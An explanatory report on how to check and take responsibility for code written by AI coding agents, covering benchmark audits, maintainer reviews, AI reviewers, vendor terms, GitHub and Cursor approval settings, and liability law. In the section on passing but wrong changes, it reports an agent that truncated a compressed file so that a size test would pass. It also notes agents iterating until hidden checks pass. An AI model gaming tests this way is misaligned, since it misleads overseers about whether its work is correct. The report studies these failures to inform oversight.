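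A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. If 20 scenarios run 50 times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 97%. Even then, all 30 failures could come from one scenario, which would mean it fails 60% of the time.

The software has to work with services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team had agents build working copies of six of them. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes a visit in October 2025, when the team already had demonstrations of the copies and of simulated users testing against them. He was struck that the product manages users' permissions, because security software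 is the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code.

Willison was less convinced by the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending under $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room to improve, but Willison finds the method far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer. McCarthy's account gives no figures for faults found after release, so it shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable the software is. The later advice from navan.dev, which is more cautious than the two rules, is to start with one narrow, tedious kind of task, and preferably to use a system in which obvious changes go through automatically and risky ones wait for a person.

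### How a change can pass and still be wrong

The simplest reason is that the criteria cover too little. Suppose the club's agent handles JPEG photos with these three lines, which use the Pillow library:

```python
photo = Image.open(upload)
photo.thumbnail((1024, 1024))
photo.save(destination)
```

The second line shrinks the photo to fit within 1,024 pixels in width and height, keeps its proportions and never enlarges it. The third saves it without the original file's hidden data, including the location. A JPEG of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels becomes 1,024 × 768 with no location, as criterion 4 requires.

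But many phones store an upright photo on its side and record in the same hidden data how software should turn it. The third line discards that record too, so every such photo appears sideways on the site. The volunteer had left out a rule about photos being the right way up because nobody could want anything else. A reviewer who knows Pillow would notice that the code lacks the one line needed to turn the picture. The secretary would notice the problem while trying criterion 8, but only if they picked an upright photo.

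Yao and colleagues found a similar fault in a DeepSWE task about changing several items of a list at once. The instruction `a[::-1] = a` should reverse a list, turning [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. One agent's code copied the items one at a time within the same list, overwriting some before reading them, so it would produce [1, 2, 1]. The code passed the official tests because they always copied from a separate list.

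An agent can also satisfy a check in a way that defeats its purpose. In another DeepSWE task, a test checked that one compressed file was shorter than another. The agent's code cut the end off the first file, with a comment saying "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". This made the file shorter but impossible to decompress.

Hiding the scenarios, as StrongDM does, makes this kind of cheating harder. McCarthy compares hidden scenarios to the data that machine learning researchers hold back during training so they can test the model fairly afterwards. That test stops being fair if the researchers keep adjusting the model until it passes, and StrongDM's agents keep working until the scenarios pass. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of getting through because the scenarios miss its fault. If the agent produces 20 different faulty versions, the chance that at least one gets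 through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Rerunning the scenarios won't help, because they will miss the same fault each time.

The third danger arises when one agent writes both the code and the tests. If an agent wrongly assumes that the school's grade tool should skip absent pupils, it will also write tests that require this. Those tests will pass on the faulty code and fail once somebody corrects it.

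### How often passing work is faulty

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 submissions, including some by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each one, an AI agent listed what the task description required and wrote new tests for anything the submission seemed to get wrong. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own solution passed it and the submission failed it. A second agent then threw out tests of anything the description didn't require.

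By this standard, 34.4% of the passing submissions broke a requirement of their task. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE was designed to avoid weak tests. AI agents made these judgements, so some may be wrong about what a description required, but anyone can rerun the tests that support them.

Many faults depend on how a particular piece of code works, so a requester writing criteria before the code exists would find them hard to foresee. On three of the study's benchmarks, an agent studied each task, its tests and its solution, and wrote extra tests before looking at any submission. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the submissions that the full audit rejected. When the agent also examined up to three submissions per task and reused the resulting tests on the rest, the figure rose to 72.4%.

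Maintainers can also reject code that does everything the task asked. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's result by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

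METR's maintainers objected to some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and to others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. On the same benchmark, Yao and colleagues found a broken requirement in only 7.6% of passing work. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that many of the maintainers' objections were about things that weren't in the issue.

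Most of the study's limitations make it understate what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favored the agents.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller experiment, suggests how much of this a team could put into its criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the project developers' tests. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a fault in its main function.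 METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original work.

Most of those complaints were predictable. A team can state once that every change needs tests and documentation, and a program can check the formatting. It's harder to write a criterion that rules out brittle or hard-to-read code, which was a problem in two of the four.

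### Turning a maintainer's judgement into criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed the benchmark FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The second version appeared in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

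The developers wrote weighted criteria for each task and marked some as blocking. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, however good the rest is. Some criteria test for thoroughness, meaning whether the agent handles things it should work out from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

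At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change that passes every blocking criterion can still lose marks on the others, so this score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the model's changes. The score can't be lower than the share of changes with full marks or higher than the share that pass every blocking criterion.

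Every model that Cognition tested on both versions did worse on the second. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6%, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks are larger and marked more strictly, so the fall doesn't show how much the stricter criteria matter by themselves. Cognition's explanation is that models have become very good at following careful, complete instructions but still struggle with what users leave unsaid.

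FrontierCode shows that people can put much of a maintainer's judgement into criteria. But each task took an expert at least a working week, including the time to build the task, and few requesters would spend that long to avoid an hour of reading. Even the experts needed examples of real code to work from. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because closer checking often uncovered unusual cases that the original missed.

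### What people find when they read a change

Older research suggests that finding defects is a smaller part of code review than most people assume. Bacchelli and Bird classified hundreds of review comments at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about 14% of the comments were about defects. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reported a similar share at Microsoft, about 15%, and found that at least half of the comments were about maintainability.

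These percentages are shares of comments, so they don't show what share of the defects reviewers caught. One comment in seven may be worth having if it stops strangers from deleting the club's photos. But the percentages do show that tests alone can't replace most of what reviewers did, because maintainability is about the next change. The agent might write the limit of 1,024 in three places and pass every test. When the club later raises the limit, the next agent may change two of them and miss the third.

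People might care less about this if agents did all future maintenance. In 2025, METR thought that somewhat unlikely, because clear, well-documented code helps whoever works on a large project.

Reviewers say they review agents' work more closely than people's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. If they were still unsure after review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

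The survey records what people say they do, and careful reading doesn't always catch mistakes. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions. Telling them that AI had written a revision made no clear difference. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is when a team would most want a reviewer to notice errors.

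### How far AI reviewers can be trusted

If people read too slowly and acceptance criteria miss too many faults, a second agent could review the change. Nearly half of the organisations in LeadDev's survey already relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. To judge a reviewing agent, a team needs its *detection rate*, the share of faulty changes it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound changes it flags. The team needs both because an agent that flags every change has a perfect detection rate but doesn't help tell faulty changes from sound ones.

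Yao and colleagues compared a reduced version of their audit, which examines a few submissions and reuses the tests, with the full version. The reduced audit flagged 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had rejected, but their totals imply that it also flagged about 57% of those the full audit had cleared (947 of 1,666). A flag therefore raised the chance that a submission was one the full audit had rejected only slightly, from 43% to 49%.

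This comparison is harsh in one way, because the researchers think most of the disagreements came from unclear task descriptions, not faulty tests. It is also generous, because both versions could check their tests against a correct solution, which a reviewer of new work doesn't have. The full audit was itself done by AI, so 72.4% measures agreement with a more thorough AI reviewer, not the share of real faults caught.

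AI reviewers do find problems that people have missed. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, one of its auditing agents found a security weakness in code that an open-source project had already accepted, and a person confirmed it. AI reviewers are also cheap. The researchers estimate that the full TestJack audit cost about $9 per submission, less than a few minutes of most engineers' time. But an AI reviewer may report a problem and still let the work continue, as Abdo and Brom's checking agent usually did.

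A reviewer that resembles the author is likely to miss the same things. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes this objection to StrongDM's method, in which AI both writes the code and judges the scenarios. When a person writes tests for someone else's code, the tests are useful because that person brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes.

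The effect can be large. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of its tasks, and a reviewer with independent judgement would catch 80% of the misreadings. Faulty work then gets through in 2% of tasks. If the reviewer is the same model and repeats nine in ten of the misreadings, faulty work gets through in at least 9%. The Stanford article argues for this effect from principle but doesn't measure it. The evidence from TestJack suggests that a reviewer can still catch some faults when it shares the agent's model, since GPT-5.5 audited some work that came from GPT-5.5. But the auditor had access to the correct solution, which would expose many misreadings that it might otherwise have shared.

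Using a different model for the review may help, though models trained on similar code can make the same mistakes. For the grade tool, a second model wouldn't know the school's rule about absent pupils unless somebody had written it down. A person who knows the rule could check the expected results in the tests in a few minutes, which is usually a better use of their time than reading the code that calculates them.

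### Changes that may not need reading

Criteria are most likely to be enough when they describe nearly the whole change. For example, if an agent replaces an outdated function name throughout a project, a search can confirm that the old name is gone and the existing tests can confirm that everything still works. Routine library updates are similar, provided the tests cover what the project uses the library for. So are one-off scripts, such as one that charts last year's membership figures, if the user can check the chart against a few known totals.

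The need for review also depends on whether anyone would notice a mistake and could undo it. The club could quickly fix photos in the wrong order, but it couldn't undo the leak of an address. Code that handles permissions, payments, personal information or permanent deletion deserves human review even when every test passes, and so does code that many later changes will build on. StrongDM's permissions software is an exception to this advice. But few teams can test against hidden scenarios and working copies of six outside services, and the company hasn't shown how often its software fails.

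Most changes contain some of each, so the volunteer can read part of the photo feature's code and skip the rest. The tests already cover the upload limit well, so reading that code would add little. Criterion 5 shows that the server refuses Ben's request to delete Asha's photo, but the agent may have left another way to delete it. To find out, the volunteer has to look at every place in the new code that removes a file.

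## What contracts, platform controls and law say about review

Suppose the volunteer reads the deletion code, misses one way to delete a photo, and merges the change. A month later a stranger finds that way and uses it to delete every picture the club has. Under the terms of most coding tools, the provider would owe the club little or nothing. The club could have set up GitHub to require a second person's approval, but the approval wouldn't show whether that person had read the code.

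### What customers agree to

Providers generally give customers the rights to the code an agent writes and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and legal. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found this pattern in 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. OpenAI's terms, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against legal claims over output, but not if they had ignored or switched off the relevant safety features. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, also found that users were liable for both their inputs and the outputs.

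Cursor's *Terms of Service* are typical. Users are responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and bear all the risks of using them. The company limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more. A developer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120. Companies that have signed a master agreement with Cursor come under that agreement instead, so a large customer may have negotiated something better. (SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but the documents discussed here call it Cursor.)

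Treude points out that such terms treat anything an agent does as use of the tool by its user. One programmer might read a suggested line and accept it, while another hands over a task in the evening and finds 40 changed files in the morning. Both are equally responsible under the terms, although the second had much less chance to see what was happening. Treude thinks this arrangement made sense when people supervised the tools closely. He suggests research on assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving a plan, making the change and merging it.

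### Five questions at nine steps

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, followed that suggestion by comparing providers' terms with what their products let people and agents do. In August 2026 they collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, on four coding tools (Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and GitHub's general controls. The collection includes 18 policy documents from seven providers. The September version of the study follows a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying.

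They asked five questions about each event. For the approval of a Copilot pull request in a repository that requires approvals, the answers are:

- *Authority:* Who may act? Someone other than the agent and the person who assigned the task.
- *Execution:* Who acted, and under whose name? Another person, using their own account.
- *Verification:* Who has to check, and does the software enforce it? A reviewer does, and GitHub blocks the merge until enough people have approved.
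- *Consequence:* Does the provider or the customer answer for the result? The customer does.
- *Record:* What evidence remains? A log entry shows that someone submitted a review.

Contracts and project records don't always identify the same party. When Copilot writes a change, the project's history names the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, but the terms make the customer responsible. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the user's own account, with a label in the text. A team that checks who did what may therefore find an agent's name or a colleague's, depending on the tool.

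None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in this sense. Where the word "assignment" appears, for example, it means transferring a contract or licence. A customer may have a duty to check the output, but the terms don't specify whether to do it before running the tests, merging the code or deploying it.

GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in three documents for volume-licence customers, who are the most likely to run agents on a large scale. Those customers may still have a duty to check. General law can impose one, and so could the Microsoft product terms that GitHub's documents refer to, which Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve.

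The four tools also differ in what they require before a merge:

| Tool | Before a merge | Duty to check output in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request | Stated for individuals, not found for volume licences |
| Claude Code | In auto mode, it blocks the merge of a pull request that no person has approved; otherwise it only advises review | Stated for consumers and businesses |
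| Cursor | An agent can approve changes up to a set level of risk | Stated |
| Devin | The documentation recommends human review | None found |

The first two tools require a person to act, with some qualifications. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides which actions to block, and a person can retry a blocked merge by approving it manually. The mode is on by default for some plans, but not for enterprise accounts or unattended sessions. Copilot's app has an "agent merge" option that lets a user tell a session to fix whatever is holding up a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. The finding about Devin's terms is weak because it rests on website terms, not a product agreement.

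### The controls a team can turn on

GitHub's ordinary controls also apply to an agent's pull requests. With *required approvals*, nobody can merge a pull request until a set number of people have approved it. A *code owners* file lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and a team can require one of those people to approve any change to their part. Other settings cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards, or require approval from someone other than the last person to change it.

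According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a requester's approval of the agent's pull request doesn't count towards the required number. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a stricter rule, under which the requester can't approve it at all. Both rules require approval from someone else, so a programmer can't get round a requirement for independent review by having an agent write the change. GitHub in effect treats the requester as the author, and researchers' counts of independent review depend on whether they do the same.

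The rule has no effect unless the repository requires approvals. The walking club's volunteer works alone and has probably never turned that setting on, so they can merge the photo feature without anyone else's approval. Turning it on would mean giving the secretary access to the repository and asking them to approve code they can't read.

Most of the controls are optional in this way. Farrag and Saber list 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place. According to the vendors' documentation, teams can turn 13 of them on or off, or sometimes bypass them. The documentation didn't clearly state the default setting for nine of the 15, so Farrag and Saber inferred it and recorded all nine as off by default.

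By default, GitHub requires a person to click a button before its automated checks run on Copilot's work. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off this requirement because waiting for the click delayed test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository. Even with the requirement on, a person can click the button without having read the code.

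Settings can also combine to let unreviewed code into a project. Suppose a programmer approves an agent's change and sets it to merge automatically when the tests pass, but the agent then adds another edit. Automatic merging stays on because the agent has permission to write to the branch, and the approval still counts unless the team has turned on the setting that cancels it after new edits. If the tests pass, the new edit can merge before the programmer has seen it.

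### When the approver is an agent

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that can approve pull requests itself. A team describes which changes are safe and sets a maximum level of risk. The agent then rates each pull request and can approve those that meet the criteria. It won't approve a change if Cursor's other AI reviewers have reported a problem that needs a person's attention. A pull request also can't loosen the rules for its own approval, because the agent uses the rules from before the change.

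The agent waits about eight minutes for the other AI reviewers and withholds approval if one is still working. But if a reviewer skipped the change or never started, the agent decides without that reviewer. By default, a finished run reports a successful check even if the agent declined to approve, so a team that relies on that check alone to control merging could merge a change the agent had turned down. On Cursor's Team plans every member can edit the agent's settings, while on Enterprise plans only administrators can.

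Cursor's sample instructions, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, tell the agent not to approve changes that require a code owner's review. They also tell it never to request a review from the company's security team, because an AI security check covers that work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a user of Cursor's forum reports that the agent rated another Cursor agent's change as low risk but declined to approve it because an expected comment was missing, even though the automated review had passed. The user couldn't tell whether the refusal was a bug.

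Farrag and Saber contrast this product with Cursor's terms, which make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion. Suppose a company lets one Cursor agent write a change and another approve it, and the change wipes a customer database. Under the terms, the company was responsible for evaluating the change, even though only Cursor's product evaluated it. The terms and the product don't strictly contradict each other, because someone who delegates a duty usually remains responsible for it. A separate clause makes the user solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring when code runs automatically, but no clause covers automatic approval.

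Programs have merged routine updates for years, but they followed fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests. Cursor's agent assesses each change before approving it. In August, Farrag and Saber found only one vendor offering this. GitHub became the second on 1 September, when *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's reviewer give approvals that count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

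A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the same reviewer to pull requests by Copilot's coding agent. The September announcement includes no exception for those pull requests. If none applies, GitHub would not count the requester's approval but would count one from another Copilot product.

### What an approval leaves behind

The documents Farrag and Saber collected contain no record that the customer carried out the duty to check. GitHub's audit log for organisations shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or only a comment, or what the reviewer looked at. Someone who reads the whole diff and merges it without submitting a review leaves no record of having read it.

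The log also keeps these entries for only 180 days. After that, a pull request's page normally still shows who approved the change, but not why they approved it or whether they opened the file with the fault in it. Farrag and Saber therefore overstate the loss when they conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed the change and why.

It is harder to tell whether an agent formed the judgement. GitHub's log has a field that marks actions by AI agents, but Cursor's approval agent can run under a team's shared account, and no page in the collection confirms that GitHub would mark that account as an agent.

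The study's claims about what is missing warrant some caution. The researchers originally claimed eight times that a vendor's documentation lacked something, and later readers found the supposedly missing item in five of those cases. The test of the broader claim about missing records was less formal. The collection also leaves out OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro.

Documents can't show what teams do. A company may keep its own review checklists, or require approvals that its staff give without reading what they approve. Farrag and Saber don't claim that the missing records have harmed anyone, and their material contains no dispute that depended on a missing record.

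### What the law adds

*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the next five years of code review. Several expected that people would still have to review AI-written code so that someone was responsible for it, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits.

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but they seldom apply to coding agents. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing students. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk.

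An agent could still write part of a high-risk system, such as an AI program that ranks job applicants. Article 26(2) will require an employer that uses the program to assign someone suitable to oversee the rankings, but it doesn't require anyone to read the agent's diff. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies more directly to ordinary software, which it expressly counts as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, through national laws that member states must adopt by that date. Even a manufacturer that wasn't careless must compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, including injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied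 outside a commercial activity.

Suppose a company sells a photo-storage app, and a fault in agent-written code deletes a family's pictures. The family could claim the cost of recovering them. They would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the code was poorly reviewed. Proof of careful review wouldn't free the company from liability, and neither would its terms of service. Terms like Cursor's would limit what the company could then recover from the agent's provider. If the fault had instead exposed the family's home address, that alone wouldn't support a claim under the Directive, though it might support one under data protection law.

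Records of review could still matter in such a case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. An approval with only a name and a date would give the court little evidence of how the fault passed review.

A Canadian ruling gives a limited idea of how courts might treat a company that blames its AI. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to compensate the customer. The case concerned advice to a customer, not code, and the tribunal didn't have to decide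 whether a company could recover such compensation from the AI's supplier.

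## Who should check the work and answer for it

An agent loses nothing when its change deletes the walking club's photos, so care has to come from people or organisations that do lose something. How careful they are depends partly on how much they stand to lose.

Suppose an agent's change has a 4% chance of causing a failure that would cost a company $50,000. A careful review would cut that chance to 2%, so the review is worth 2% of $50,000, or $1,000, to the company. The review takes an hour of an engineer's time, which costs $100, so the company should want it done.

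The engineer may have less reason to review carefully. Suppose they would personally bear 5% of the loss, through a smaller bonus and a weekend of repairs. Careful review then saves them $50 on average. If the hour it takes comes out of their evening, or out of work their manager judges them on, it costs them $100, so they are better off skimming the change and approving it. Careful review would become worthwhile for them if their share of the loss rose above 10% or if the hour cost them less than $50.

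The calculation leaves out professional pride and loyalty to colleagues, which also make people careful, but it still shows why telling engineers to take more care may not work. The company could make reviewing less of a burden for them by counting it as part of their job. Making them bear more of the loss is riskier, because an engineer who suffers for every failure and gets no credit for a useful feature has a reason to reject good changes.

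Better agents further weaken the incentive to review. If the chance of failure falls to 0.4% and a review still halves it, the review is worth $100 to the company, which only covers its cost, and $5 to the engineer. The company could reasonably skip the review. But an engineer who is used to skimming safe changes may also skim the next risky one.

### Doing the check and answering for it

A company can divide checking among tests, agents and people, but answering for the result requires someone to answer to. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the walking club, the volunteer is the actor and the committee is the forum.

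A coding agent can meet only part of this definition. It can explain its change, and the committee can question the agent and judge its answer. But the agent can't face consequences. If the club stops using it, the company that sells it loses a customer. So an agent can do some of the checking but can't answer for the result.

The person who answers for the work doesn't have to do every check. The volunteer can rely on a test of the upload limit, but if a 40 MB photo gets through, the volunteer still has to explain why to the committee. The secretary checks the feature only by trying it on a phone, and doesn't answer for the code.

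### The person who asked for the change

The requester is best placed to check the work first, because they know what they wanted. In *Anti-patterns*, Willison tells developers never to submit a pull request containing code they haven't reviewed themselves. Otherwise they leave the real work to colleagues, who could have prompted an agent themselves. The requester should also read the agent's description of the change, since agents write convincing descriptions. Willison recommends including evidence of the review in the pull request, such as notes on manual tests or a video of the feature working.

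*How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* (Bakker, 2026) gives the requester even more of the checking. The developer who opens a pull request should understand its effects and risks, though not necessarily every line, and should use agents to look for bugs before anyone else sees it. Colleagues are then asked to help only with real decisions. For example, the developer might explain that a default setting has changed and ask whether anyone sees a way this could fail. If nothing needs discussion, and the team has enough trust and automated checks, Bakker would merge the change without further review.

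Requesters tend to miss the same things when checking the work as they did when writing the request. The club's volunteer didn't think of upright photos when writing the issue, and probably won't think of them when checking the result. Requesters also want their feature finished, so they are tempted to accept a doubtful answer. And some can't read code. The teacher who asked for the grade tool can check that the average is right for last term's class, but not that the program keeps the grades private.

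### A reviewer with no stake in the change

An independent reviewer brings different assumptions from the author's and isn't working to the author's deadline. A code owner also knows the surrounding code and, as GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* points out, past failures and operating limits that aren't recorded in the repository. GitHub advises running an AI review first so the author can fix obvious problems before a colleague reviews the change.

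The colleague then follows a ten-minute routine. They look for weakened automated checks, search for new code that duplicates existing code, and trace the most important piece of logic from input to output. For any significant change in logic, they ask for a test that fails on the old code.

Auditors also have reasons to want a second person to check the work. Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, examines SOC 2, a standard for assessing how well service companies control their systems. It requires companies to authorise, test and approve changes, regardless of who or what wrote them. Since October 2022, its guidance has included *segregation of duties*, meaning that nobody approves or tests their own work. The guidance isn't mandatory, but auditors often build their tests around it. In practice, they look for one named person responsible for a change and a different one who approved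 it.

A second name is useful only if that person reads the change, and Randall doubts that people will keep reading. He draws on research into automated systems dating back to a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge, which cites evidence that people can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour when watching something that rarely changes. A reviewer who finds a fault in one change out of twenty stays alert, but one who finds a fault in one out of five hundred learns to expect none. Reading code is more active than watching a radar screen, so the half-hour figure may not apply, but rarely finding faults probably still makes reviewers less attentive. GitHub cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code contained more duplication than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving it.

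Randall suggests giving reviewers specific questions, such as whether a test reproduces the reported bug, because people are better at answering these than at finding rare faults. He would also limit how much each person reviews, and have reviewers keep building in the same part of the code so that they still understand it. For the riskiest changes, he would use two people who challenge each other, as pilots do. He acknowledges that similar remedies haven't solved the problem in other industries.

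### The managers who set targets and staffing

Managers, rather than reviewers, usually decide how many changes a reviewer receives and how much time there is to review them. Managers also decide whether an hour of review helps or harms an engineer's appraisal. In the $50,000 example, a manager could change both the engineer's 5% share of the loss and the $100 that reviewing costs the engineer.

Targets can also push engineers to produce more changes and check them less. Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of its developers to use its code editor, Kiro, every week and closely tracked how many did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. By October 2026, a memo to the company's engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, called such measures deeply flawed. The memo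 says that targets for AI use or the amount of code can raise costs and complexity. It recommends measuring long-term outcomes instead, but says that these are slow to appear and hard to measure, and that AI use currently correlates well with them.

Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the same memo suggests looking at the tenth of teams with the lowest AI adoption. The memo also tells engineers that finding no benefit from AI in their work is a legitimate result. Neely wonders whether an engineer who reports no benefit will end up among the people being watched. A reviewer who wants to slow down a popular tool has a similar worry.

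But managers can't find the missing permission check in the club's deletion code. If they had to answer for every line, they would either slow everything down or approve whatever they were given. They are better placed to answer for reviewers' working conditions, including workload, training and deadlines.

A manager can also approve a type of change in advance, as teams do when they let a program merge routine library updates. Randall argues that someone still answers for these updates, because a person decided to allow them and recorded the decision in a settings file. A manager who approves agents' changes this way should answer for the choice of which types to allow.

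### The company that makes the agent

An agent's maker can fix a fault once for everybody. If the agent tends to leave out permission checks, a thousand customers would each need a reviewer who notices, while the maker could correct the habit in the next version. The maker also sees more of the agent's failures than any customer does. If it had to pay for some of those failures, it would have a stronger reason to reduce them.

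But the maker doesn't know what the committee decided about deleting photos, and the same fault could lose one customer a few pictures and put another out of business. Randall uses this to explain why several providers protect customers against copyright claims but none covers incorrect code. A provider can estimate how often copyright claims will arise and cap what it pays, but losses from faulty code depend on each customer's business. In the example, even a reviewed change causes an average loss of $1,000 (2% of $50,000), far more than a provider could cover on a change it sold for $5.

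Full compensation would also leave customers with little reason to review anything. A narrower duty avoids this by making the maker answer only for what it promises about the tool. The maker is at fault if the club blocks edits to the route-map code and the agent's software lets one through, but not if the volunteer forgot to mention route maps. Most providers currently accept much less responsibility than this, as the earlier examples of contract terms showed.

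### When it is fair to blame the approver

The person who approved the work is usually the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines this pattern in accidents involving automated systems, and describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility for a system's behaviour to someone who had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains the term by comparison with a car, whose crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

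Matthias, as summarised by Farrag and Saber, argues instead that when the operator of a machine can't fully predict its behaviour, it may be wrong to hold the operator responsible, but the machine can't bear responsibility either. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*. The gap can usually be avoided with coding agents, because their code sits in a pull request before it runs. The volunteer can't predict what the agent will write, but can read it and refuse to merge. The gap is harder to avoid when an agent acts directly on production, or when changes arrive too fast for anyone to read.

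*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), by Romanchuk and Bondar, treats that last case as an organisational problem. It says an approver needs both authority and capacity. *Authority* is the formal right to make a decision that binds others or can't be undone, whether or not the person understands it. *Capacity* is the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into a change, what it does and how it might fail. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both.

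A responsibility vacuum can occur even when everyone does their job. Suppose a department head can block a release but can't read the code, while a junior engineer understands the code but has no right to block anything. Neither can properly answer for the release, because that takes both authority and capacity. Romanchuk and Bondar call approval without understanding *ritual review*. Their paper contains no data on how common it is, but it suggests asking whether an approver had enough time, enough knowledge and the power to refuse before blaming them.

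**Time** is the easiest to check. Randall imagines a reviewer with 200 agent-written pull requests a week. At GitHub's figure of ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 33 hours. If the reviewer has 25 hours, each change gets an average of seven and a half minutes, so spending longer on a complicated one leaves less time for the others.

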